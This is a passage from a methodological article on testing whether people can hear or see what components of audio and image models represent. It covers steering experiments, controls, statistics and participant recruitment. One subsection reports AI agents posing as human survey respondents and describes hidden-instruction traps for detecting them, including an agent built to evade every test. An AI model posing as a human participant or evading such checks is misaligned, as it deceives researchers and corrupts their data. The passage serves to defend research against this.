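For audio extracts, researchers could first set a minimum level of faithfulness, then ask listeners separate questions about fit and sound quality to choose among the methods that reach it. If the classifier had to give the same answer for the extract as for the full mixture in at least 70% of cases, L2I would be excluded and all three versions of L-MAC would remain. The more selectively fine-tuned version has the highest ratings of those three, and its better sound would then be a legitimate reason to choose it.

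## Hearing or seeing the effect of changing a component

Suppose listeners can pick out the clips that activate a component of a voice model by listening for creakiness. Creaky voices also tend to be low, so the component may respond to low pitch rather than creakiness. Sorting natural recordings can't distinguish these explanations, because it only shows which properties accompany high activations. In an intervention, researchers change one thing, keep the rest fixed and observe what follows.

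Researchers can change the input, for example by removing the creak from a recorded voice but keeping the pitch, and ask people to predict whether the activation falls. They can also change the activation while a model generates speech and ask people what they hear in the output. A component may pass one test and fail the other. For example, it could respond to creakiness in a recording even though nothing later in the model uses it.

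### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Advocates of feature visualisation claim that it isolates what a unit responds to. If so, synthetic images should reveal the causes of a unit's activation better than photographs do, because a photograph of a dog's eye, for example, nearly always includes the dog's face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this argument on feature maps from GoogLeNet in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

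Participants studied nine reference images for a feature map, then saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated it. Each copy had a plain square covering a different area. The researchers had tried every position for the square and used the two that gave the lowest and highest activation. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation, so they needed to know which part of the photograph activated the feature map.

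Each of the five conditions had fifty online participants. They were right 60% of the time with no reference images and 67% with synthetic ones. They scored 66–67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important area. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain these scores, because two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better.

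The 60% scored without references is a better baseline than the 50% expected from guessing. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object would have scored 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area. The reference images therefore added at most about four points to what a person could score by looking for the most prominent part of the photograph.

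In the earlier experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants with natural reference images scored 92% when choosing between two different photographs. Evidently, people can know which photographs activate a unit without knowing which part of the photograph is responsible. But the covering task is also harder, because the two copies sometimes had similar activations, and participants tended to do better when the difference was larger. Accuracy also varied a lot between units. One that seemed to respond to yellow and black was fairly easy, while accuracy on another was clearly below chance.

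A square also removes every visual property of what it covers. If it covers a wasp, the colour, stripes and shape all disappear, so even a correct answer doesn't identify which property matters to the unit. Sound editing could separate such properties. A researcher could make two versions of a creaky clip, one with the creak removed and one with the pitch raised, and ask listeners which change lowers the activation more. The study would still need a comparison group without reference clips, because listeners might simply choose the more drastic edit.

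### Steering a music model

Changing a component's activation during generation is called steering. Singh and colleagues steered MusicGen by adding a component's direction $w_j$ to the activations $x$:

$$x'=x+\alpha\beta w_j.$$

Here $\beta$ is the component's highest activation on the clips that activate it most, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength and was 1 in the tests. The prompt was always "Simple melody". Steered and unsteered clips started from the same random numbers, so any difference between them came from the steering.

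Ten listeners each heard ten sets of clips. Each set contained a target clip that strongly activated the component and three candidates: the unsteered music, the steered music, and music steered by the same amount in a random direction. Listeners picked the candidate that they thought matched the target. They chose the steered clip 66 times out of 100 and each of the others 17 times, while guessing would give about 33 each.

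The random direction controls for the size of the push. Any large enough push might make a simple melody louder, denser or rougher, and so closer to a fully produced target, whatever the component represents. A researcher who compared only the steered and unsteered clips would attribute that change to the component. If only the size of the push had mattered, listeners would have chosen the two altered clips about equally often. Instead, they chose the randomly steered clip no more often than the unsteered one.

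Two equal-sized shifts in a model's activations can disturb its output by different amounts. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Decodability Is Not Controllability*, using a speech synthesiser called dots.tts. When they shifted its early activations along the difference between two speakers, a speech recogniser's word error rate was 47.5%, compared with 8.9% after a random shift of the same size. The shift along the speaker difference also did not make the voice more like the intended speaker.

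Singh and colleagues' random clips may likewise have sounded almost the same as the unsteered ones, which would also explain the equal scores of 17. An ABX test between the random and unsteered clips would show whether listeners could hear the difference. If they couldn't, the experiment hasn't ruled out that listeners preferred the steered clip merely because it sounded different.

Steering with a different component would be a stricter control than steering in a random direction, because the model also has some use for that component's direction. It would also show whether the effect is specific to the component being tested. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) illustrates the need for this control in a model that holds spoken conversations. Four random directions left the emotion of the model's speech almost unchanged, so the emotion directions worked by that standard. But only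 steering towards sadness produced the intended emotion. When the researchers steered towards anger or surprise, the strongest competing emotion was happiness. A listener might therefore correctly hear more emotion in speech steered towards anger than in randomly steered speech, without hearing anger.

### How far the 66% generalises

The ten listeners heard only components from the 50 that seemed easiest to steer. Singh and colleagues had ranked the components using CLAP, a model that measures how similar two sounds are. They compared the steered and unsteered music with each component's ten strongest clips. Steering increased the similarity for only 268 of the 1,071 components (25%) across all six autoencoders, ranging from 15% to 35% depending on the autoencoder.

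By CLAP's measure, steering at full strength made the music less like the target for most components, whereas random changes in similarity would have done so for only about half. Perhaps such strong steering spoiled the music. Weaker steering might have worked for some of the components that did worse.

The listening test is good evidence that steerable components exist, which is what Singh and colleagues set out to show. It doesn't estimate how often steering a component has the expected audible effect. For that, listeners would need to judge a random sample of components, including those with poor CLAP scores. Such a sample would also reveal any components whose effect people can hear but CLAP misses.

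### Steered speech

Zheng and colleagues ran a larger listening test on VoxCPM2, a speech synthesiser that imitates the voice in a reference recording. They computed directions from pairs of speakers rather than taking them from a sparse autoencoder. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the model's activations for two speakers, the direction from A to B is $h_B-h_A$. As a control, they used a random direction of the same size, with any part along $h_B-h_A$ removed.

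Listeners heard a new recording of speaker B and chose which of two synthesised clips sounded more like that person. With 60 pairs of speakers and five judgements per pair, each comparison had 300 answers. Listeners preferred steering in the first of eight layers to the control 72.3% of the time, even with ties counted against it. The control had made the voice less like speaker A by an automatic measure, so it was not an inert alternative. Steered speech also sounded nearly as natural as unsteered speech, losing only 0.12 points on a scale from −3 to 3. (Zheng and colleagues call this an ABX test, but X was a different recording from both A and B, so listeners were judging resemblance and not just whether two clips differed.)

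The same experiment shows that a layer can contain information that the model does not use there. A simple classifier could identify the speaker from the activations for the reference recording with 94.7% accuracy in the first layer and 97.0% in the last. By the automatic measure, steering those activations brought the voice closer to speaker B than to speaker A for all 60 pairs in the first layer, but for none in the last.

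In this model, only the final position in the sequence controls the sound, and no information moves there from the reference recording after the last layer. A component found in the recording's last-layer activations might pass a sorting test even though amplifying it would have no audible effect.

A failed steering test can wrongly suggest that a component contains no information about the property being tested. In dots.tts, steering the main network never brought the voice closer to speaker B than to speaker A. But the part that produces the sound also receives a separate speaker embedding, which the researchers had left unchanged. Removing that embedding reduced the similarity to the original speaker from 0.849 to 0.006. The main network did contain information about the speaker, but the separate embedding kept the voice from changing.

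In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) changed single sparse autoencoder components in CosyVoice3, another speech synthesiser. Changing one component raised the probability of laughter from 0.015 to 0.791, according to a classifier. Changing another could stretch the average duration of the speech from 3.96 to 10.57 seconds or shorten it to 2.75. The stretched speech would clearly sound slower without a listening test to confirm it, but laughter does need one, because a classifier might respond to bursts of breath that people wouldn't call laughing.

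Making speech convey an emotion may require changing several components at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) kept the text and speaker fixed and found that emotional variation was spread over multiple components, some associated with pitch or brightness. If listeners hear anger when a researcher amplifies the whole group, this confirms the effect of the group but not of each component, since one amplified alone might only raise the pitch.

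### When listeners know the intended change

In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) collected 1,279 sets of ratings in 32 listening sessions to compare ways of changing the piano, the singer's apparent sex or the tempo in music from the model Ace-Step. Listeners could move a slider through seven strengths of a change while the music played.

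Listeners knew the intended change and rated from 1 to 5 how successfully the music adopted it "without sounding unnatural or losing its original musical identity". Steering only two of the model's layers with directions computed from contrasting prompts had the highest average rating, 3.32. Sparse-autoencoder steering in the same layers averaged 3.22.

These ratings are useful for choosing a control method, but they are weaker evidence of what a component represents. The question combines the success of the change with its side effects, the same problem as a single rating for fit and quality. Someone told to expect more piano may also notice a faint piano they would otherwise have missed. No method in the comparison used a random direction, so we can't tell how much of the 3.32 rating any disturbance would have received. The sparse-autoencoder directions also combined between 25 and 105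 components, depending on the concept, so the ratings don't apply to any single component.

The slider could support a test with correct answers. Listeners would hear the clips without knowing the concept and say whether the piano, the voice or the tempo had changed. They could then put the clips in order of the seven strengths, which would show whether a larger change in activation produces a larger audible change.

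### Seeing one attribute change in an image

An image experiment has already used another attribute as the comparison. *Explaining in Style* (2021) presents StylEx, which explains an image classifier by training an image generator alongside it. The generator builds each image from a list of numbers, and StylEx changes these one at a time to find the ones that most affect the classifier's answer. For example, changing one number might add glasses to a face and make the classifier more likely to call the person old.

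Participants saw two animations of one attribute changing, then picked which of two other animations showed the same attribute. The wrong answer showed another attribute from the same set of six, so they had to tell attributes apart, as in the cross-component test described for voices. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table compares StylEx with an earlier way of choosing attributes, and gives the share of images for which changing up to ten attributes reversed the classifier's answer.

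| Classifier | People correct, StylEx | People correct, earlier method | Answers reversed, StylEx | Answers reversed, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96.0% | 78.3% | 83.2% | 14.3% |
| Perceived age | 98.3% | 85.0% | 93.9% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.6% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 14.6% |
| Cats or dogs | 93.3% | 65.0% | 25.0% | 1.0% |

For images of leaves, people recognised both methods' attributes equally well, but changing the earlier method's attributes rarely changed the classifier's output. A visible change may not affect the model being explained, so the researcher has to measure both whether people recognise the change and whether it changes the model's output.

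Other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the attribute with the largest effect on perceived age. All but one of the StylEx attributes had a word that every participant used, compared with fewer than half of the earlier method's attributes. Watching a single thing change seems to make it easier to name, though people also share a vocabulary for faces and pets.

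StylEx changes numbers in the generator, not the classifier. The experiment shows that people can see what the generator changed and that the classifier responds to the new image, but not that the classifier contains a component for glasses. The generator might also have added wrinkles too faint for participants to mention, and the classifier might be responding to those. Adding glasses with ordinary photo editing and measuring the classifier's response again would help show whether it responds to the glasses themselves.

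A generator can also leave out the features that the classifier uses. One trained on images of the retina without involving the classifier produced only images that the classifier labelled healthy, and changing their attributes reversed none of the classifier's answers. When the classifier was involved in training, changing attributes reversed 100% of the answers.

### Synthesising a voice from one component

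The components from the LISE study could be tested in a similar way, because a speech synthesiser that accepts speaker embeddings can turn them into sound. Wu and colleagues did this with SpeechT5 and published a "prototype" voice for each component, but they left systematic evaluation for later.

Synthesis would remove several problems with natural clips. If $e$ is a speaker's embedding, $w_k$ a component and $g$ the synthesiser, listeners could compare

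$$g(e)\quad\text{and}\quad g(e+\delta w_k)$$

on the same sentence, where $\delta$ sets the size of the change. The two clips would have the same words, language and starting voice, with no stadium noise in one and studio silence in the other. Starting from a real speaker is also safer than synthesising $w_k$ alone. Real embeddings combine many components, so one component by itself may be unlike anything the synthesiser encountered in training.

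The synthesiser may add an audible difference that the component does not represent. Suppose a component represents only low pitch, but most of the low voices in the synthesiser's training data were also creaky. The synthesiser may then add creak whenever the embedding indicates a low voice. Listeners will agree that the component sounds creaky, even though the creak comes from the synthesiser. The synthesiser can also hide a difference if its output does not depend on the part of the embedding that the component changes.

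Repeating the test with a second synthesiser, trained on other voices, would reveal some of these artefacts. Researchers could also run the synthesised speech back through the speaker model to check that the weight on component $k$ rose and the other weights barely changed. In the most convincing check, listeners would learn the component from synthesised pairs, then sort natural recordings of speakers with high and low weights on it, matched for pitch. If they had learned to listen for a creak that only the synthesiser added, they would score about 50%.

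## Controls, confounds and statistics

Matching the test voices for pitch, as in the check above, rules out one wrong reason for passing a listening test. A score can also be too high because the researcher tested the easiest components, or look more certain than it is because all the answers are about the same few clips.

### Choosing components and clips

If researchers test only components that seem meaningful, the score doesn't apply to the rest of the model. Choosing components at random avoids this. For each of their nine vision models, Zimmermann and colleagues drew a layer at random and then a unit from that layer. Drawing from all the units at once would have favoured the later layers, which usually have more units.

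Hand-picking features does not always make much difference. In Borowski and colleagues' experiment, participants did only slightly better on feature maps chosen because they looked interpretable than on randomly chosen ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but ten participants were too few to reliably detect a modest difference. Selection probably mattered more in Singh and colleagues' test of steered music, which used the 50 components that seemed easiest to steer.

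Test clips should be new to the participants, who might otherwise remember them from the reference set. They should also be excluded from the method's training data. An autoencoder may learn a component specific to a handful of its training clips, and a test on those clips would overestimate how well people can recognise the component in other clips. For the same reason, the clips used to write a label should not be used to test it.

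One unusual clip can also distort a component's score. To avoid this, Zimmermann and colleagues prepared many trials for each unit, each with its own reference images and pair of test images. They divided the most activating images into nine bands by how strongly they activated the unit, and for each trial drew one reference image from each band, so that no trial had a stronger reference set than another.

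Foils should match the right answers in everything except how strongly they activate the component. If the clips with high activations are also louder, listeners can sort them by loudness, so the researcher should set all the clips to the same level. The researcher should also match the clips on the speaker's sex, language and recording conditions. Foils from a similar component, discussed earlier, instead test whether people can tell the two components apart.

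Matching voices too closely can hide what a component represents. If a component represents low pitch, listeners may hear it clearly in unmatched voices but will fail a test in which all the voices have the same pitch. It is therefore best to report scores both with and without matching. A component that scores 90% with unmatched voices and 50% with voices matched for pitch is audible, but listeners heard only pitch or something correlated with it.

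### Placebo explanations and random components

A group that receives no explanation shows how well people do unaided. In the image-covering experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues found that this group scored 60%, so the 67% scored with synthetic images was an improvement of only seven percentage points.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that comparing an explanation with no explanation is not enough when the outcome is satisfaction. It expects almost any explanation that isn't obviously false to please people more than none, and cites early evidence that uninformative explanations can satisfy them about as well as informative ones. It proposes a better baseline, and a natural candidate is a placebo explanation, which has the form of an explanation but no useful information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) notes that many studies have relied on ratings of satisfaction, trust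 and confidence, which are hard to compare between studies. Testing whether people understand the model is less subjective than collecting these ratings.

Placebos are also useful in tests with correct answers. For a voice component, the placebo could be six labelled clips from an unrelated component. If listeners still score 60%, they are getting some of the answers from the test clips themselves, perhaps because voices with high weights tend to sound unusual. The difference between the placebo score and the score with the real clips shows how much the real clips helped.

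Using a random component as a control tests the method rather than the explanation. The researcher draws a random direction in the embedding space, ranks the speakers along it and plays the extremes, as for a real component. Listeners may do quite well, since many directions will partly separate men from women. Wu and colleagues compared LISE with two other methods but not with random directions, so we don't know how much of the 83.9% would also come from playing the extremes of a random direction.

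Such controls are uncommon. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) examines 607 papers that test explanations on people. It reports that most of the user studies lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. The participants and tasks were also often unlike the people and situations the explanations were meant for. A missing baseline weakens an individual result the most, because without one nobody can tell whether 67% is a good score.

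### Running the session

Participants should not know which method produced a component or which result the researchers hope for, because either could influence their answers. A researcher who believes that a component means "creaky" may also be tempted to replace a clip that doesn't sound creaky, so researchers should use a written rule to select the clips before anyone listens to them.

Instructions can also influence what participants look for. Zimmermann and colleagues asked only which set of reference images fitted a test image better. Mentioning colours or shapes might have made participants look for those and miss something else.

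Practice trials reduce the chance that someone scores low because they misunderstood the task. Catch trials, which have obvious answers, identify people who aren't paying attention. Zimmermann and colleagues gave each participant at least five practice trials, 40 real trials and five catch trials. They rejected anyone who got more than one catch trial wrong, read the instructions for less than 15 seconds, finished in under 135 seconds or chose the same position on the screen in over 90% of trials.

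These and other checks removed 43% of the trials. When so much data is rejected, the researcher's choice of exclusion rules can greatly affect the result, so the rules should be fixed before any answers are collected. The catch trials must also be easy for people who can't recognise the component. If they are just easier versions of the real trials, rejecting participants who fail them removes people who find the task hard, which raises the average score. Publishing the rejected answers, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, lets others check how much the exclusions affect the result.

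Feedback helps people learn the task, but it can also teach them about the component being tested. Zimmermann and colleagues gave feedback after every trial, which was safe because no participant saw the same unit twice. In a test like LISE's, where listeners judge several voices for one component, feedback on the first voice would turn it into an extra reference clip for the next. Repeat participation raises the same problem, and Zimmermann and colleagues excluded 10,570 trials solely because the workers had already taken part.

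### The score needed to beat guessing

In the LISE study, 25 listeners judged two or three voices for each component, so each component should have 50 or 75 judgements. If every judgement is an independent guess, the probability of at least $k$ correct answers out of $n$ is

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\frac1{2^n}.$$

By the usual standard, a component beats guessing if this probability is below 0.05. But the LISE study tested 35 components, so about one would have passed by luck if listeners had only guessed. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the limit to about 0.0014.

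| Judgements | Needed for a single component | Needed after correcting for 35 components |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 (64%) | 36 (72%) |
| 75 | 46 (61.3%) | 51 (68%) |

All 32 LISE components that scored above 70% meet the corrected standard, because the lowest possible score above 70% with 50 judgements is 72%. (The published median of 84.8% is impossible with either 50 or 75 judgements, so some answers may be missing, in which case the thresholds would shift slightly.)

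Holm's correction, which Zimmermann and colleagues used to compare models, gives the same protection but is less strict. It compares the smallest of the 35 probabilities with 0.05/35, the next with 0.05/34 and so on, and stops at the first probability that exceeds its threshold.

### Twenty-five listeners and three voices

These thresholds are too generous because the 75 answers concern only three voices. Suppose a component represents nothing audible, but all 25 listeners agree about each test voice for some irrelevant reason, such as the background noise. Each voice then has a 50% chance of ending up in the right group. The probability that all three do, giving a perfect score of 75 out of 75, is $1/8$. With two voices, it is $1/4$. Across 25 components with three voices and ten with two, we would expect

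$$\frac{25}{8}+\frac{10}{4}\approx5.6$$

perfect scores from components that represent nothing.

Real listeners won't agree so completely. Suppose instead that the share of listeners who judge a voice correctly varies from voice to voice around 50%, with a standard deviation of $\tau$. The score from $m$ voices and $n$ listeners then has the variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{0.25-\tau^2}{mn}.$$

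With three voices, 25 listeners and $\tau=0.2$, the standard deviation is 12.7 percentage points, compared with 5.8 if the answers were independent. The 75 answers give about as much precision as 15 independent ones. A single component would now need to score about 71% to beat guessing, or about 88% after correcting for 35 components. More listeners would hardly help, because they reduce only the right-hand term, and even with an unlimited number the standard deviation would be 11.5 points.

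LISE's overall result is much less likely to be due to chance because it rests on up to 95 test voices. Even if listeners agreed completely about every voice, the overall score from guessing would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/95}$, or 5.1 points. LISE's 83.9% is more than six standard deviations above 50%, while PCA's 59.1% is less than two above. So it is well established that people can hear LISE's components in general, but much less certain which of the 35 they can hear, and not entirely certain that they can hear PCA's at all.

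The psychologist Herbert Clark described this problem in 1973, when he criticised language experiments that treated their participants as a sample of people but their words as the whole language. An experiment that compares 20 nouns with 20 verbs may only have found a difference between those 40 words. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases the usual analyses gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. In the voice example, if listeners agree completely, two correct voices out of three give 50 correct answers out of 75, enough to pass the uncorrected threshold. The probability of getting at least two voices correct by chance is 50%, ten times the intended 5%.

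The habit persisted in other fields. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, note that researchers use photographs of particular people to represent whole social groups but seldom account for the choice of photographs in their analysis. A listening test that uses three speakers to represent "Type A" has the same problem if its analysis ignores the choice of speakers.

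### A model with both people and voices

The standard solution is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much listeners and items vary and takes both into account. Let $y_{\ell v}$ be 1 if listener $\ell$ judges voice $v$ correctly, and let $k$ be the component that the voice is testing. Then

$$\log\frac{P(y_{\ell v}=1)}{P(y_{\ell v}=0)}=\beta+u_\ell+c_k+w_v,$$

$$u_\ell\sim N(0,\sigma_u^2),\quad c_k\sim N(0,\sigma_c^2),\quad w_v\sim N(0,\sigma_w^2).$$

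Here $\beta$ is the overall level of accuracy, $u_\ell$ the listener's ability, $c_k$ how easy the component is to hear and $w_v$ how easy the voice is to classify. The model treats listeners, components and voices as samples from larger populations. A large $\sigma_w$ rightly increases the uncertainty about $\beta$ and $c_k$.

Psycholinguists used to run two tests, one on participant averages and one on item averages. In *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, Baayen argues for replacing these with a single multilevel model, and for using a logistic model (as above) when answers are right or wrong. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) covers the design and statistical power of such experiments.

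The LISE data could support this model, because 95 voices are enough for a reasonable estimate of $\sigma_w$. A term for each combination of listener and component would be a sensible addition, since a listener who misinterprets the reference clips may get all of that component's voices wrong. But with only two or three voices per component, the estimates of $c_k$ would remain imprecise even with this model, and it would pull extreme ones towards the average. It would probably give C9, which scored 100%, a somewhat lower estimate.

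### Sensitivity and response bias

Accuracy also depends on how readily listeners say "Type A". Signal detection theory, introduced earlier to compare single clips with pairs, separates this tendency from the ability to hear the difference. Let $H$ be the share of high voices that a listener calls "Type A" and $F$ the share of low voices. The sensitivity $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime") and the response bias $c$ are

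$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big(z(H)+z(F)\big),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A $d'$ of zero means that the listener can't tell the groups apart. A negative $c$ means a tendency to say "Type A".

| Listener | High voices called "Type A" | Low voices called "Type A" | Accuracy with equal numbers | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
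| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Lenient | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 1.64 | −0.82 |

The two listeners hear the difference about equally well, but the lenient one scores 7.5 points lower. The lenient listener's score also depends on the mix of voices, which was uneven for most of LISE's components. The lenient listener's expected accuracy is 80% with two high voices and one low one, but 65% with one high voice and two low ones. The neutral listener's expected accuracy is 80% with either mix.

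It would be difficult to calculate $d'$ for one listener on one LISE component, because with two or three voices $H$ and $F$ are often 0 or 1, where $z$ is infinite. Pooling the answers avoids this but underestimates sensitivity when listeners have different biases. For the two listeners in the table, pooling gives 1.54. A mixed-effects model can handle both problems by predicting whether the listener says "Type A" instead of whether the answer is right:

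$$P(\text{says "Type A"})=\Phi\big(b_\ell+d_k x_v+w_v\big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $x_v$ is $+\tfrac12$ for a high voice and $-\tfrac12$ for a low one, $b_\ell$ is the listener's tendency to say "Type A", and $d_k$ is the sensitivity for component $k$. Alternatively, the researcher can play one high and one low voice in random order and ask which is "Type A", so that a listener's tendency to say "Type A" neither helps nor hurts their score.

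### What agreement adds

Suppose two components each score an average of 60% on ten voices. For the first, 60% of listeners are right about each voice. For the second, all listeners are right about six voices and wrong about the other four. Two listeners give the same answer 52% of the time for the first component and 100% for the second.

The low agreement suggests that the difference is faint, or that only some listeners can hear it. If listeners make their errors independently, a majority vote of 25 listeners would classify about 85% of such voices correctly. The perfect agreement shows that listeners share a clear rule that differs from the model's. With more listeners, a majority vote would still score 60%. The researcher should listen to the four misclassified voices to find out what the rule is.

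Listeners might agree perfectly and still score 50%, so agreement between them can't replace accuracy. But it can show that a failed component has a consistent sound that the reference clips misrepresented, which is a reason to repeat the test with different clips.

### Who the listeners should be

A claim that people can hear a component needs to specify which people. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and mid-2022 and found that 88.2% gave no reason for the number of participants. Among the 126 purely quantitative studies, 88.1% reported no power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

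Peters and Carman also found that 68.2% of the papers drew conclusions about people or users in general. The papers with these broad conclusions did not have significantly larger samples, except in a repeat analysis of the quantitative papers that left out those not yet peer reviewed. They counted a paper's conclusions as broad if it had even one sentence such as "People prefer item-centric … explanations", while "Participants preferred" would have counted as restricted. The 68.2% therefore partly measures how researchers write, a weakness that the finding about sample sizes doesn't share.

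Earlier research found that a technical background affects how people respond to explanations, yet 70.4% of the 152 studies aimed only at laypeople gave no sign of having asked participants about it. Technical background may matter less for recognition tasks, since Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between laypeople and participants who knew about vision networks. For a listening test, experience with voices is more relevant. Phoneticians should take part if the method is for forensic work, and ordinary listeners if it is for the public. Testing both groups would show whether a low score is due to the component or to a lack of training.

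Listeners' native language matters because an accent obvious to a native speaker may be inaudible to someone else. Listeners who don't speak the language can also be useful, because if they sort the voices as well as native speakers do, the component probably doesn't depend on the words or a subtle accent.

Wu and colleagues' participants were adults who reported normal hearing. Some people don't know they have lost some hearing, so self-report can miss listeners who can't hear the high frequencies that distinguish a breathy voice. In a laboratory, researchers can measure the quietest tone a person can hear at each frequency. Online, they can at least check whether participants are wearing headphones by playing sounds that are easy to tell apart over headphones but hard to tell apart over loudspeakers.

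### Online participants who use AI

Researchers who recruit online now also have to consider whether respondents are people or AI agents. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026) reports how often respondents on seven platforms failed tests for AI agents. The researchers chose five tests that people rarely failed and agents often did. One analysed typing patterns, and others used hidden instructions that only an AI would read or questions that are much easier for an AI than for a person. Of 211 people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. The rate was 6.0% on Prolific and 41.0% among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers recruited through the company CloudResearch.

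Some of those who failed may have been people who broke the rules, for example by pasting in text they had looked up, so 41.0% is not a precise estimate of the share of agents. The Mechanical Turk sample also had only 100 respondents. The platform stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, but many of the interpretability studies described earlier used it.

*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) gives a less reassuring figure for Prolific, where 45% of participants in a pilot study tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. The two results are compatible because copying or pasting doesn't prove that someone used AI, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss people who only use AI to improve their own answers.

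The effect on a listening test depends on whether the AI can hear. An agent that can't process the audio will guess and pull the score towards 50%. Diwan and colleagues' workers on Mechanical Turk were right 64.4% of the time with labels that had passed the automated screening. If 41% of those answers had been guesses, the other workers would have been right

$$0.5+\frac{0.644-0.5}{1-0.41}\approx74.4\%$$

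of the time. There is no evidence that this happened in their study, but the example shows how much guessing by agents could lower a score. An agent that can process audio is more worrying, because it may do well where people would not. The researcher would then conclude that people can hear a component when only a model has recognised it.

Most listening tests collect clicks, so they need an extra question to use the analysis of typing, the most effective of Zhang and colleagues' tests. Asking participants to type what the "Type A" voices have in common would provide typing to analyse and also produce candidate labels. Rilla and colleagues recommend combining measures, such as blocking copy and paste, hiding instructions in the page and asking for spoken answers, because no single one deals with every threat. They also point out drawbacks, for example that advanced agents might notice and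 ignore hidden instructions, and that recording voices is effective but raises privacy concerns. Anders, Buder and colleagues (2026), in *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, likewise recommend several layers of protection that researchers keep updating.

Zhang and colleagues also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests, and the tests never caught it. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, versus 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to earn $1, so there is little incentive to use one at present. That could change as agents become cheaper. Supervised in-person sessions are the safest option, and a listening test can be small enough to make them practical.

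### Spending the same budget differently

Wu and colleagues collected 2,375 judgements about LISE. Zimmermann and colleagues collected 2,520 for each model and type of explanation, with 30 people judging each of 84 units. Three people answered each trial, so each unit's 30 judgements covered ten different pairs of test images.

They based this design on a power analysis. In a pilot study with members of their own laboratory, two models differed by 10 percentage points, and the standard deviation was 15 points. They calculated that detecting this difference would require at least 86 units per model, but used 84 so that the trials divided evenly among 63 participants. At $2.79 each, the accepted participants cost about $176 per model and type of explanation.

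To compare designs for voices, suppose that the average accuracy is 75%, and that true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points between components and 20 points between voices within a component. The table shows the standard error for a single component and for the average over a large model's components, using 2,400 judgements each time. It leaves out differences between listeners.

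| Components | Voices per component | Listeners per voice | Error for one component | Error for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 3 | 2.9 points | 3.7 points |
| 32 | 3 | 25 | 12.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 40 | 20 | 3 | 6.6 points | 1.9 points |
| 80 | 10 | 3 | 9.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 800 | 3 | 1 | 24.3 points | 0.9 points |

Sampling a few components heavily is best for a claim about those components, whereas sampling many components lightly is best for a claim about the whole model. The 32-component design, which resembles LISE's, is a poor choice for either purpose. Testing 40 components with 20 voices each would be more precise for both. LISE has only 35 components, so testing all of them removes the uncertainty about which components to sample, but not the uncertainty about each one.

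Research on other kinds of human evaluation mostly supports using more items rather than more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating for each of $n$ documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings for each of $n/2$ documents. In simulations of comparisons between two models, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that the best split depended on the measure. More items were better for counting which model won on each item, but more ratings per item were better for measuring the average error. More ratings per item make sense when the aim is to estimate how people's opinions about each item are distributed. A listening test has a correct answer for each voice, so it is closer to counting wins.

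The total number of responses needed is also uncertain. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that changing how the analysis resampled the data could raise this number from 500 to 2,500 for measures including accuracy. A pilot study to estimate how much listeners and voices vary is therefore worthwhile.

Playing more voices per component also makes better use of listeners' time. Wu and colleagues' participants heard six reference clips for every two or three judgements, or 305 clips in total. In the design with 40 components, 24 people could each learn ten components, hearing six reference clips and judging ten voices per component. Each person would hear 160 clips, few enough for a single supervised session.

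## Replacing human judges with models

Two dozen listeners can test 40 components, but a sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands. Singh and colleagues estimated 18 hours of listening for an autoencoder with 65,536 components, assuming that only about 1% of them would ever be active. In practice, one of their autoencoders had 2,344 components that were neither too rare nor too common to study, and all their autoencoders together had 4,697. Playing ten ten-second clips for each of the 4,697 would take 130 hours, not counting the time needed to answer questions.

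A model judge, an AI model that does the evaluation task instead of a human participant, removes most of this cost. For text, a language model usually reads passages that activate a component and writes a label, and then a judge uses the label to predict the component's activations in new passages. In the original version from 2023, called simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the component activates at each token (a word or piece of a word). In a simpler version, called detection, it only predicts whether a passage activates the component. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that detection and open models cut the cost about 150-fold.

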